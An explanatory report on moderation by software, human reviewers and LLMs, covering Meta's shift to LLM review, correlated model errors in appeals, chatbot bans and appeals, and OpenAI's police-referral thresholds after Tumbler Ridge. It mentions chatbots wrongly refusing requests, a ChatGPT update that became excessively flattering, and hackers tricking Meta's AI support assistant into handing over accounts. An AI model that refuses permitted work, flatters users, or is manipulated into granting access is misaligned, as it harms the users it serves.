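Separate error rates for decisions by software alone, by people alone and by both together would be useful, but published figures mostly combine them. Meta's precision figure covers decisions by both its software and its reviewers. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Software removed 153 million of the 175 million, but the report doesn't give separate reinstatement figures for those.

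Platforms also contradict themselves about which decisions software made. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their DSA reports, but they marked none of their records in the EU's public database for the same six months as fully automated. X marked practically all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the posts the day they appeared. Pinterest recorded 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere.

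Software made 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity, and 55% of the complaints about those removals succeeded. For violence and incitement, software made only 11% of the removals, and 16% of the complaints succeeded. This could mean that people make fewer mistakes than software, or that reviewers can quickly see when software has mistaken an elbow for nudity but tend to agree with a colleague about an ambiguous threat.

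Demotions show a sharper contrast. Software alone made all of Facebook's demotions for nudity, and Meta lifted 56% of those that users contested. It lifted only 4.5% of contested demotions that followed a fact-check. For these, fact-checkers rate a claim and software then applies most of the demotions. The low rate may mean that fact-checkers are careful, or that their ratings are hard to overturn.

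Meta's own precision figures suggest that its automated decisions were more accurate than those involving people. In late 2025, precision was 96% for Facebook's automated decisions in the EU and a little over 90% for all its removals worldwide. If the two figures were comparable and software made 81% of the removals, as it did in the EU earlier that year, then only about 64% of the removals involving people would have been correct.

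The real figure is probably higher, because enforcement may be less accurate outside the EU and the two measures may define a correct decision differently. Reviewers get the posts that software can't classify with confidence, so they could have a higher error rate than software even if they were more accurate on every kind of post.

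## Can language models replace the reviewers?

If reviewers are no more accurate than software, a platform has little reason to pay for them. Meta argues that large language models (LLMs) are now better than its reviewers on average. By June 2026, LLMs were handling about half of the cases Meta would once have sent to a person.

### How an LLM reviewer works

An ordinary classifier infers a rule from labelled examples. An LLM reviewer instead gets the written policy in its instructions, along with the post and any context the platform supplies, such as the conversation or a transcript. It can return a verdict, the clause the post broke and a reason.

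*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to review videos with language models. The researchers told each model to act as an expert moderator and asked it a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol. If any answer in a category was yes, the system flagged the video.

Staff can change a rule the same day by editing the model's instructions, without retraining it. The model can also give a written reason for its verdict, which a colleague can check and a user can dispute. But the reason is generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict.

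Meta trained its LLMs partly on human reviewers' past decisions about appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Those models therefore learned both the policy and the reviewers' habits, probably including some of their mistakes.

### Where an LLM can go in the pipeline

The most cautious use of an LLM is to clear harmless posts out of the review queue. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was doing this when an LLM was highly confident that a post broke no rule. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 queued posts break a rule, and an LLM clears 5,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewers then have half as many posts to read, and 19% of those posts break a rule instead of 10%. The 50 missed violations stay up unless somebody reports them.

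An LLM can also make the first decision, so that people review only uncertain cases and appeals. It can instead advise a reviewer, which works best when it points to a passage or outside evidence without giving its verdict. It can also review appeals, including appeals against another model's decisions.

Among other platforms, Google has tested an LLM to advise its reviewers, and Kuaishou has tested a model that judges reported videos. Chance and Chang see the retirement of the Perspective API classifier as part of a broader shift to LLMs. None of this shows what share of human decisions other platforms have handed over to models.

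### Meta's plan, and the pace of the change

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and moderation of scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods.

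Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers. The system must meet accuracy targets and beat the existing methods in every test, and Meta keeps monitoring it once it is in use. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the decisions with the most serious consequences.

According to early results in Meta's announcement, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. It said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but gave no accuracy figure for any language.

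Three months later the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of all human review requests. For some types of content, Meta planned to raise the share to 90% or more by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the first half was replaced in 2025, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the 50% as the current level. Hutchinson's headline also applies the 90% to staff, although the figure refers to review requests. Meta could automate 90% of the requests and still keep more than a tenth of its reviewers, because the remaining cases would take longer.

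It is also unclear what counts as replacing a request. If the LLMs mostly clear harmless posts from the queue, a 50% share is much less risky than if they decide which posts to remove. The Financial Times' sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that this is the motive and cites quality instead.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

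Meta's main evidence is two averages. In a statement quoted in full in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations.

Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new system would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%, but most of the wrongful removals would remain.

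Meta hasn't published the size of the sample, how it chose the cases, which policies and languages they covered, or how often the human reviewers were wrong. A lower average error rate can hide a higher one in some languages. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of posts in every language, while an LLM misjudges 8% of posts in the major languages, which make up 90% of the sample, and 15% in the rest. The LLM's average error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers', but people who write in the smaller languages would face 50% more mistakes than under human review.

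Meta also doesn't say who decided which verdicts were correct. If its most experienced reviewers did, any mistake that they and the LLM both made would count as correct. An LLM trained on decisions by similar reviewers would be especially likely to share their mistakes. A fairer test would use a panel that hadn't seen the LLM's or the reviewers' verdicts and had enough time and background information to decide each case.

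Meta also hasn't said which model the 13% and 10% figures describe. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Financial Times reported the figures that month, and in November Meta attributed them to its "latest tests". The precision Meta publishes for its platforms can't confirm the claim either, because it combines decisions by LLMs, older software and people.

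### What employees told The Guardian

In November 2026, several unnamed Meta employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) summarizes it. One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and said that several times they had tried to raise a problem with a particular moderation team and found the whole team gone.

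The employees said the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Mistakes can also spread further because software works faster than people. One employee said it had become much harder to reach a person who could help with a complicated case, even for users who know someone at Meta. The Financial Times' sources had also complained that the models removed or hid harmless content, and that Meta had too few measures of their performance.

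Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of politically biased enforcement are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also repeated its test results.

Both accounts could be accurate. An LLM could be more accurate than the average reviewer on ordinary posts while Meta lost the specialists who understood Turkish politics or a particular kind of harassment. A test of average accuracy wouldn't show that loss. But the employees were describing failures they had seen, and some may have been worried about their own jobs. Their account is good evidence that teams disappeared, but weak evidence about how often the models are wrong.

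The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose more than sixfold, but the group may have recorded more takedowns because it became better known or searched harder. The count also doesn't show which takedowns were wrong or which ones an LLM decided.

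### How LLMs compare with professional reviewers

Levi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between language models and professional reviewers. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, so they are independent of Meta but not of the industry. They tested 1,500 videos in 12 languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers and the models looked for three categories of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content.

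| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | $25 |

Human reviewers were more accurate overall, but the cheapest models cost less than 3% as much. Gemini found as many of the risky videos as the reviewers did but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o had the opposite problem and missed more than a third of the videos about death, injury and war.

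The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their own verdicts counted as correct unless a senior colleague, who checked only a sample, changed them. In one case, all the models correctly flagged a video about a fictional serial killer that the reviewer had passed. If the senior colleague hadn't caught the reviewer's mistake, every model's answer would have counted as an error.

Some of the models' errors came from single words. Two models flagged a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content. All of the models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The models generally did worse in languages other than English.

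These results support dividing the work between people and the model more than replacing the people. If Gemini 2.0 Flash screened all 1,500 videos and people checked only the roughly 960 it flagged, the total cost would be about $680. Together they would find about 95% of the risky videos, assuming that people and the model miss different ones. People would also remove most of the false alarms. More than half the videos in this test were risky. In an ordinary queue, where most are harmless, people would have far fewer to check and the saving would be larger.

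All of these models are well out of date, so today's best would very likely score higher. But a model that scores well on a balanced test can still do poorly on a live platform. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, was right 86% of the time. It flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. At those error rates, on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, only about one in 13 flagged posts would actually be harmful.

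Some of the models in Hu's test erred in opposite directions, so switching from one to another could replace many wrongful removals with many missed violations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about coming out to one's parents. OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a demand to keep disabled children out of public schools.

### Languages, and the cost of keeping people

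Tonneau and colleagues found that neither classifiers nor GPT-5.1 could reliably pick out hateful tweets. Results were particularly poor in non-European languages. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages, because results were worse in English than in several other European languages.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) found uneven results among European languages too. A version of Claude did better than Llama-based models on English and French hate speech. In Greek, both flagged too many harmless texts, but the Llama-based models had higher precision. The best model in English may not be the best in other languages, so a platform may need to choose a model for each language.

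The low cost of LLMs matters most if human review is unaffordable. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets and people paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, made the decisions. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, the system prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and about $21 million a year for German. For all eight languages studied, it would have cost 7.9% of revenue, which is a lot for one category of violation.

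They deliberately assumed a slow and expensive form of review, so the true costs could be lower. They conclude that platforms should use AI to choose posts and leave the decisions to people. The evidence supports this well for hate speech, because the human annotators also found the boundary difficult. It is less informative about spam or nudity, where the rules are clearer and the volumes much larger.

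### The same post, different instructions

One clear advantage of LLMs is consistency. With the right settings, a model gives almost the same verdict each time it receives the same post and instructions. When Hu repeated part of the test with different random seeds, the error rates barely changed. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, and the same reviewer may decide differently late in a shift.

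However, Lu and colleagues note that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter a model's decisions about the same posts. The length of the instructions and the position of the relevant passage also affect its decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that a new format can change the verdict on particular posts while the overall scores stay the same. Two versions of a policy could each be right about 900 of 1,000 posts and still disagree about 200 of them.

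This problem is more serious for some models and kinds of change than for others. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, increasingly detailed versions of a policy. About 95% of their verdicts on random posts stayed the same across all versions. But most random posts are harmless and easy to judge, so verdicts on borderline posts could be much less stable.

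Hu tested whether models kept leaning towards the same kind of error, either false alarms or misses. The tendency stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset when Hu reworded the policy. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", which would not make a human reviewer stricter, reversed it in four of the 12.

Model updates can have similar effects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often chatbots refused to discuss social and political subjects. GPT-4.1 refused in 3.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 1.2%, and some of the changes over time were undocumented. A platform that rents its model from another company faces the same risk, although judging a post is a different task from refusing to answer. It should retest the model on the same set of labelled posts after every change to the model or the instructions,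 and check individual verdicts as well as the average.

### Is the model's confidence good enough for routing?

If LLMs decide 90% of cases, the 10% left to human reviewers need to include as many as possible of the cases the LLMs would get wrong. The obvious way to choose that 10% is to take the cases where the model is least confident.

All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A standard correction, called temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, which developers fit on labelled posts:

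corrected log odds = original log odds / T

The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is about 4.6. Dividing that logarithm by T lowers the confidence to 85% when T = 2.7 and to 62% when T = 9. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

But the correction leaves the posts in the same order, so people would still review the same least-confident 10%. Routing works better the more the errors are concentrated among the least-confident posts. When people took over the least-confident half of the cases, the error rate for the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 13.6% on all cases to 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo, it fell only from about 32% to 25%.

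Developers can measure a model's confidence by asking it how sure it is or by reading the probability it assigned to its answer. In Hu's test, the stated figures were closer to the models' real accuracy, but the probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which makes them the better guide for choosing cases to review. Some companies don't let customers see these probabilities for their reasoning models.

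Bachar and colleagues found that how well scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones depends heavily on the kind of content, even with a second model trained to predict errors. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a correct verdict got a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time on English texts, but only 66% of the time on short videos in 12 languages. Guessing would give 50%. A platform could safely automate many more decisions about the texts than about the videos, so a single target of 90% would not suit both.

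### Can a second model hear the appeal?

Sending only low-confidence decisions to reviewers never catches the errors a model makes with high confidence, so users have to appeal those. An LLM could review the appeals within seconds and at little cost, but as with human reviewers, this helps only if the LLM tends to be right where the first model was wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when chance would give 33%. On another set they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using better models may therefore not make appeals more independent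 of the original decision.

These were exam questions, and the measure doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because two models that are both wrong always agree when the only options are "violation" and "no violation". For appeals, the important number is how often the second model repeats the first model's errors.

Suppose a model removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and every author appeals. A second model reviews the appeals and decides 900 of the 1,000 correctly in each row of the table.

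| Wrongful removals it upholds | Wrongful removals it corrects | Violations it restores by mistake | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 14% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 8% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The second model is 90% accurate in every case, but the number of wrongful removals it corrects ranges from 90 to none. The reversal rate also falls as the two models share more errors, so a low rate could mean that appeals have stopped working.

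Two more papers suggest that changing the model is not enough to avoid this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built to make decisions on the task of grading work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of the decision models' confident errors, and passing cases to a second judge brought only small gains. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise notes that adding more model judges helps less than one would expect from their number. Neither paper tested moderation, but moderation models also have overlapping training data and are given the same policy.

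At Meta the overlap could be even larger, because its LLMs learned from reviewers' past appeal decisions. If those reviewers shared a misunderstanding, both the first model and the appeal model could repeat it every time. Individual reviewers' mistakes vary more, so a user whose first reviewer was careless has a fair chance with the next one.

An explanation from the author would probably help more than a new model, as it would with a human reviewer. But some people will write whatever persuades the model. Hutchinson reports that in 2026 hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access. An appeal model must be able to check what users tell it or pass claims it can't verify to a person.

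In the EU, the DSA prevents platforms from leaving complaints entirely to an LLM. Elsewhere, each company decides. Meta has promised that people will have the final say on disabled accounts, but it has not promised this for removed posts.

To measure the problem, a platform could take a random sample of the first model's decisions, have a panel find the errors, and count how many of them the appeal model repeats. If the appeal model repeats most of them, the platform should send those kinds of appeals to human reviewers.

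### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board has been cautiously positive about the change. In March 2026 its four co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). LLMs could also spare people from looking at the worst material.

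The co-chairs' concerns overlap with those of Meta's employees. LLMs still have difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and can be biased or invent facts. In a fast-moving crisis, a model may lack information about the latest events. The co-chairs also worried that LLMs would in effect determine what people may say online without human rights at the core of those decisions. They asked Meta for regular audits based on real decisions. They also asked it to publish the results of its tests across different cultures and conflict zones, including attempts to make the systems fail.

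On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an industry-wide inquiry. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work, and how outsiders could audit the results. It also asks for research on neglected languages and on images, video and audio.

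The Board has had early access to Meta's system, which could let it answer questions that outside researchers can't. But the access is confidential, so the public will learn only what Meta lets the Board publish. The most useful thing the Board could obtain is a comparison of reviewers and LLMs on the same random posts, with wrongful removals and missed violations listed separately for each language and rule.

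## How do AI companies review and hear appeals about chatbot users?

AI companies also use classifiers, human reviewers and appeals to enforce the rules for their chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The item under review is usually a private conversation between one person and a model.

Other users can't see a person's conversation with a chatbot, so they can't report it. The company learns of a violation only if its own software detects it, or if the police, a victim or a journalist later reveals it. Because the conversation has no audience, the company can't use predicted views to decide which cases reviewers see first. Random checks for missed violations are also more intrusive than on a social network, because reviewers would have to read the private conversations of people the company has no reason to suspect.

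The relevant context can extend over months. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Reading more of a user's history can also clear them. Suppose software wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 10,000 innocent messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so banning people over a single flag would wrongly ban heavy users most often.

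The possible actions also differ from those on a social network. The model can refuse a request, and the company can end the chat, warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or report the person to the authorities.

### When a person reads the conversation

OpenAI's post describes the following process:

1. Software looks for signs of a violation in what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching.
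2. A trained reviewer reads what the software flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
3. In the small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
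4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The post doesn't identify who makes the final decision about telling the police.

OpenAI treats self-harm differently. ChatGPT directs the user to crisis services. If software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, but the parent can't read the conversation.

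Some newer sanctions are automatic. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. OpenAI may pause the account if several chats end for this reason, which is somewhat like Facebook's strike system. ChatGPT could presumably end a crime novelist's chats this way too.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs its detection systems, and the company can warn, suspend or ban users (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic doesn't explain in its public summary which bans a person approves before they take effect. Google told users of its Gemini chatbot in a 2025 privacy notice that human reviewers read some chats to improve its services, after Google had separated the chats from users' accounts. Unlike OpenAI's investigators, who judge the user, these reviewers judge the model's answers.

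Child sexual abuse material follows a separate route because US law requires companies to report it once they know about it. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, 84% of them based on matches with known files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the same period. Matching a known file takes much less interpretation than assessing a conversation about violence, so these totals are weak evidence of how well companies recognize a dangerous person.

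### Refusals and thumbs-down ratings

A chatbot wrongly refusing a request is equivalent to a platform wrongly removing content, but the chatbot user normally can't file a formal appeal. They can rephrase the request or give the answer a thumbs-down. The feedback forms for ChatGPT and Claude have included a category for refusals the user thinks were unjustified, which is more informative than a thumbs-down alone.

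How developers correct a mistaken refusal depends on what caused it. If the assistant learned in training to decline that kind of request, they have to change its training. If a separate safety classifier blocked the exchange, they have to retrain the classifier or adjust its threshold. The user often can't tell which happened.

Companies mostly describe ratings as a way to improve the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told users that rating an answer lets the company train models on the conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms listed a separate exception for conversations flagged for safety review, partly to improve detection of harmful content. A flagged conversation could therefore help train the safety systems even if the user hadn't rated anything.

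OpenAI says in its post that it adjusts its detection methods in response to observed usage, new risks and expert advice. The post doesn't mention ratings or successful appeals. OpenAI may use them anyway, but no company document discussed here shows that a thumbs-down on a refusal corrects the classifier that caused it.

User ratings would make poor labels for a safety classifier unless someone checked them, because people also dislike justified refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. If users give a thumbs-down to 20% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the justified ones, the company gets 110 complaints, and only 20 concern real mistakes. A classifier trained to allow all 110 requests would learn to allow 90 that it should block.

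Training the assistant on ratings has its own risks, because a rating measures whether the user liked an answer, not whether the answer was safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

### Bans and appeals

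Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many appeals succeed. The table starts with Anthropic (2025), which covers the second half of 2024, and ends with the July 2026 update. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which cites Anthropic. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
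|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 33 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 36 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 35 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase on its page. The company may have gained users, closed large batches of fake accounts, or used a new detection system that made more mistakes. It may also have become more willing to reverse its decisions.

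The definition of a ban may have changed too. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of the terms of service and the policy on supported countries. The total doesn't separate these grounds, so it includes both people who signed up from an unsupported country and people who tried to build a weapon.

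If the 42,000 successful appeals were justified and all the bans dated from the same period, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. The figures don't provide a useful upper limit, because a reversal rate covers only people who appeal. Appeals corrected about three-quarters of the mistakes if 0.5% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, but only about 7% of them if 5% were wrong.

Anthropic's users also appeal much less often than Instagram's, who contested more than a quarter of account closures in the EU in early 2025. Perhaps more of Anthropic's bans are of throwaway accounts whose owners just open another. Some people with a good case may also give up or never find the appeal form. Anthropic could check for such cases by having people re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. This would invade privacy less than sampling ordinary conversations, since software has already flagged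 many of the banned accounts.

Users banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and the Safeguards Team can then investigate, according to *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. People banned under the Usage Policy can still export their data, so they keep access to evidence that banned Instagram users often lose. But the same team enforces the rules and hears the appeals, and Anthropic's help page includes no promise of a different reviewer.

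OpenAI accepts appeals too, and says it reviews them "to confirm the outcome". Its transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals. Some users doubt that a person looks at their case. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to fill jobs in offensive security, which involves testing systems by attacking them. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" and rejected the appeal with a standard message that ruled out further appeals. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, another customer says every appeal brought only an automated reply.

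Nobody has verified these accounts, and a person may have read the appeal even if the reply was standard. The recruiter's story is plausible, though, because a résumé listing hacking skills uses many of the same words as a request for help with hacking. A reviewer who saw the whole conversation should be able to tell them apart.

EU law may offer chatbot users less help than social network users. The Digital Services Act's rules on complaints apply to services that spread users' content to the public. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automatic detection and user reports for those features. Someone banned over a private chat may therefore have no right under the Act to have qualified staff supervise the appeal.

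### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, and five children and an educational assistant at her former school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

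After the ban but before the shooting, OpenAI publicly described how it handled such cases. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, when software detected an apparent plan to harm others, it sent the conversation to a human reviewer, who could report an imminent threat to the police. CGTN (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the software flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations describing violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to refer them to the police.

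O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review of Van Rootselaar's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

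O'Leary's letter also says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" and would have reported the account under the new ones, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If the change came before the shooting, as the wording suggests, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention doing so. A company that changes its threshold for telling the police should review its most serious old cases, because a ban removes a user's access to the chatbot but not any danger they pose to other people.

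O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds for flagging violence.

Who made the decision in June 2025 is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police but that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). In a separate suit, the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI twice rejected its investigators' recommendation. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that concern for its valuation or public image influenced the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With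 Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI asked the court in December to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, and a hearing is due in February 2027. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues it has no duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. If the court agrees, companies in OpenAI's position could largely set their own thresholds for reporting threats, unless legislators step in.

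OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers are a partial defence of the model. However, a refusal stops one answer without by itself alerting anyone, and the numbers also suggest that counting refusals across conversations could help identify people whose chats a reviewer should read.

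The province had complained that OpenAI refused to share the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In December a U.S. judge ordered the release of most of them (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), so outsiders may soon be able to judge the decision. But they will know what happened next, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would report.

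### Missed threats and wrongful reports

The case strengthens the argument for a lower threshold, but lowering it would wrongly single out more harmless people, even with good reviewers, because very few people who talk about violence go on to attack anyone. Suppose 20 users of a chatbot are planning attacks. Software flags 15 of them, along with 9,985 harmless people, and reviewers read all 10,000 cases. The reviewers could follow a strict rule that requires an explicit plan or a flexible one that doesn't.

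| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported to the police | 5 | 12 |
| Harmless people reported | 20 | 499 |
| Share of reports that concern an attacker | 20% | about 2% |

The flexible rule catches seven more attackers but reports 479 more harmless people, or about 68 for each extra attacker caught. By the same reasoning as for removing posts, the change is worthwhile if missing an attacker is more than about 68 times as bad as a wrongful report, assuming that a report prevents the attack. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if a report led to a discreet police check, but far fewer would if it usually led to jail.

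Neither rule would identify the five attackers whom the software never flagged. To find them, the company would have to flag more conversations, and its staff would read the private messages of many more innocent people. The flagging threshold therefore determines how much privacy users lose to staff review, and the company then uses the referral threshold to decide which of them to report to the police.

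OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total therefore doesn't show whether the threshold for referral is now too low or still too high.

To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also says OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so,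 investigators lacked context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider.

The dates also imply that the arrest took place around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for things he would never have done. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its description of the process mentions no way to contest a report to the police.

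Public evidence of reporting errors is lopsided, because a missed attacker can become international news, while a person whom the police visit and clear has little reason to publicize the visit. Companies are therefore likely to feel more pressure to report too many users than too few. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including what happens after it refers users to the police. To judge its threshold for reporting users, outsiders would need to know how many people's conversations its staff read, how many of those people it reported, and how many reports the police found to be groundless.
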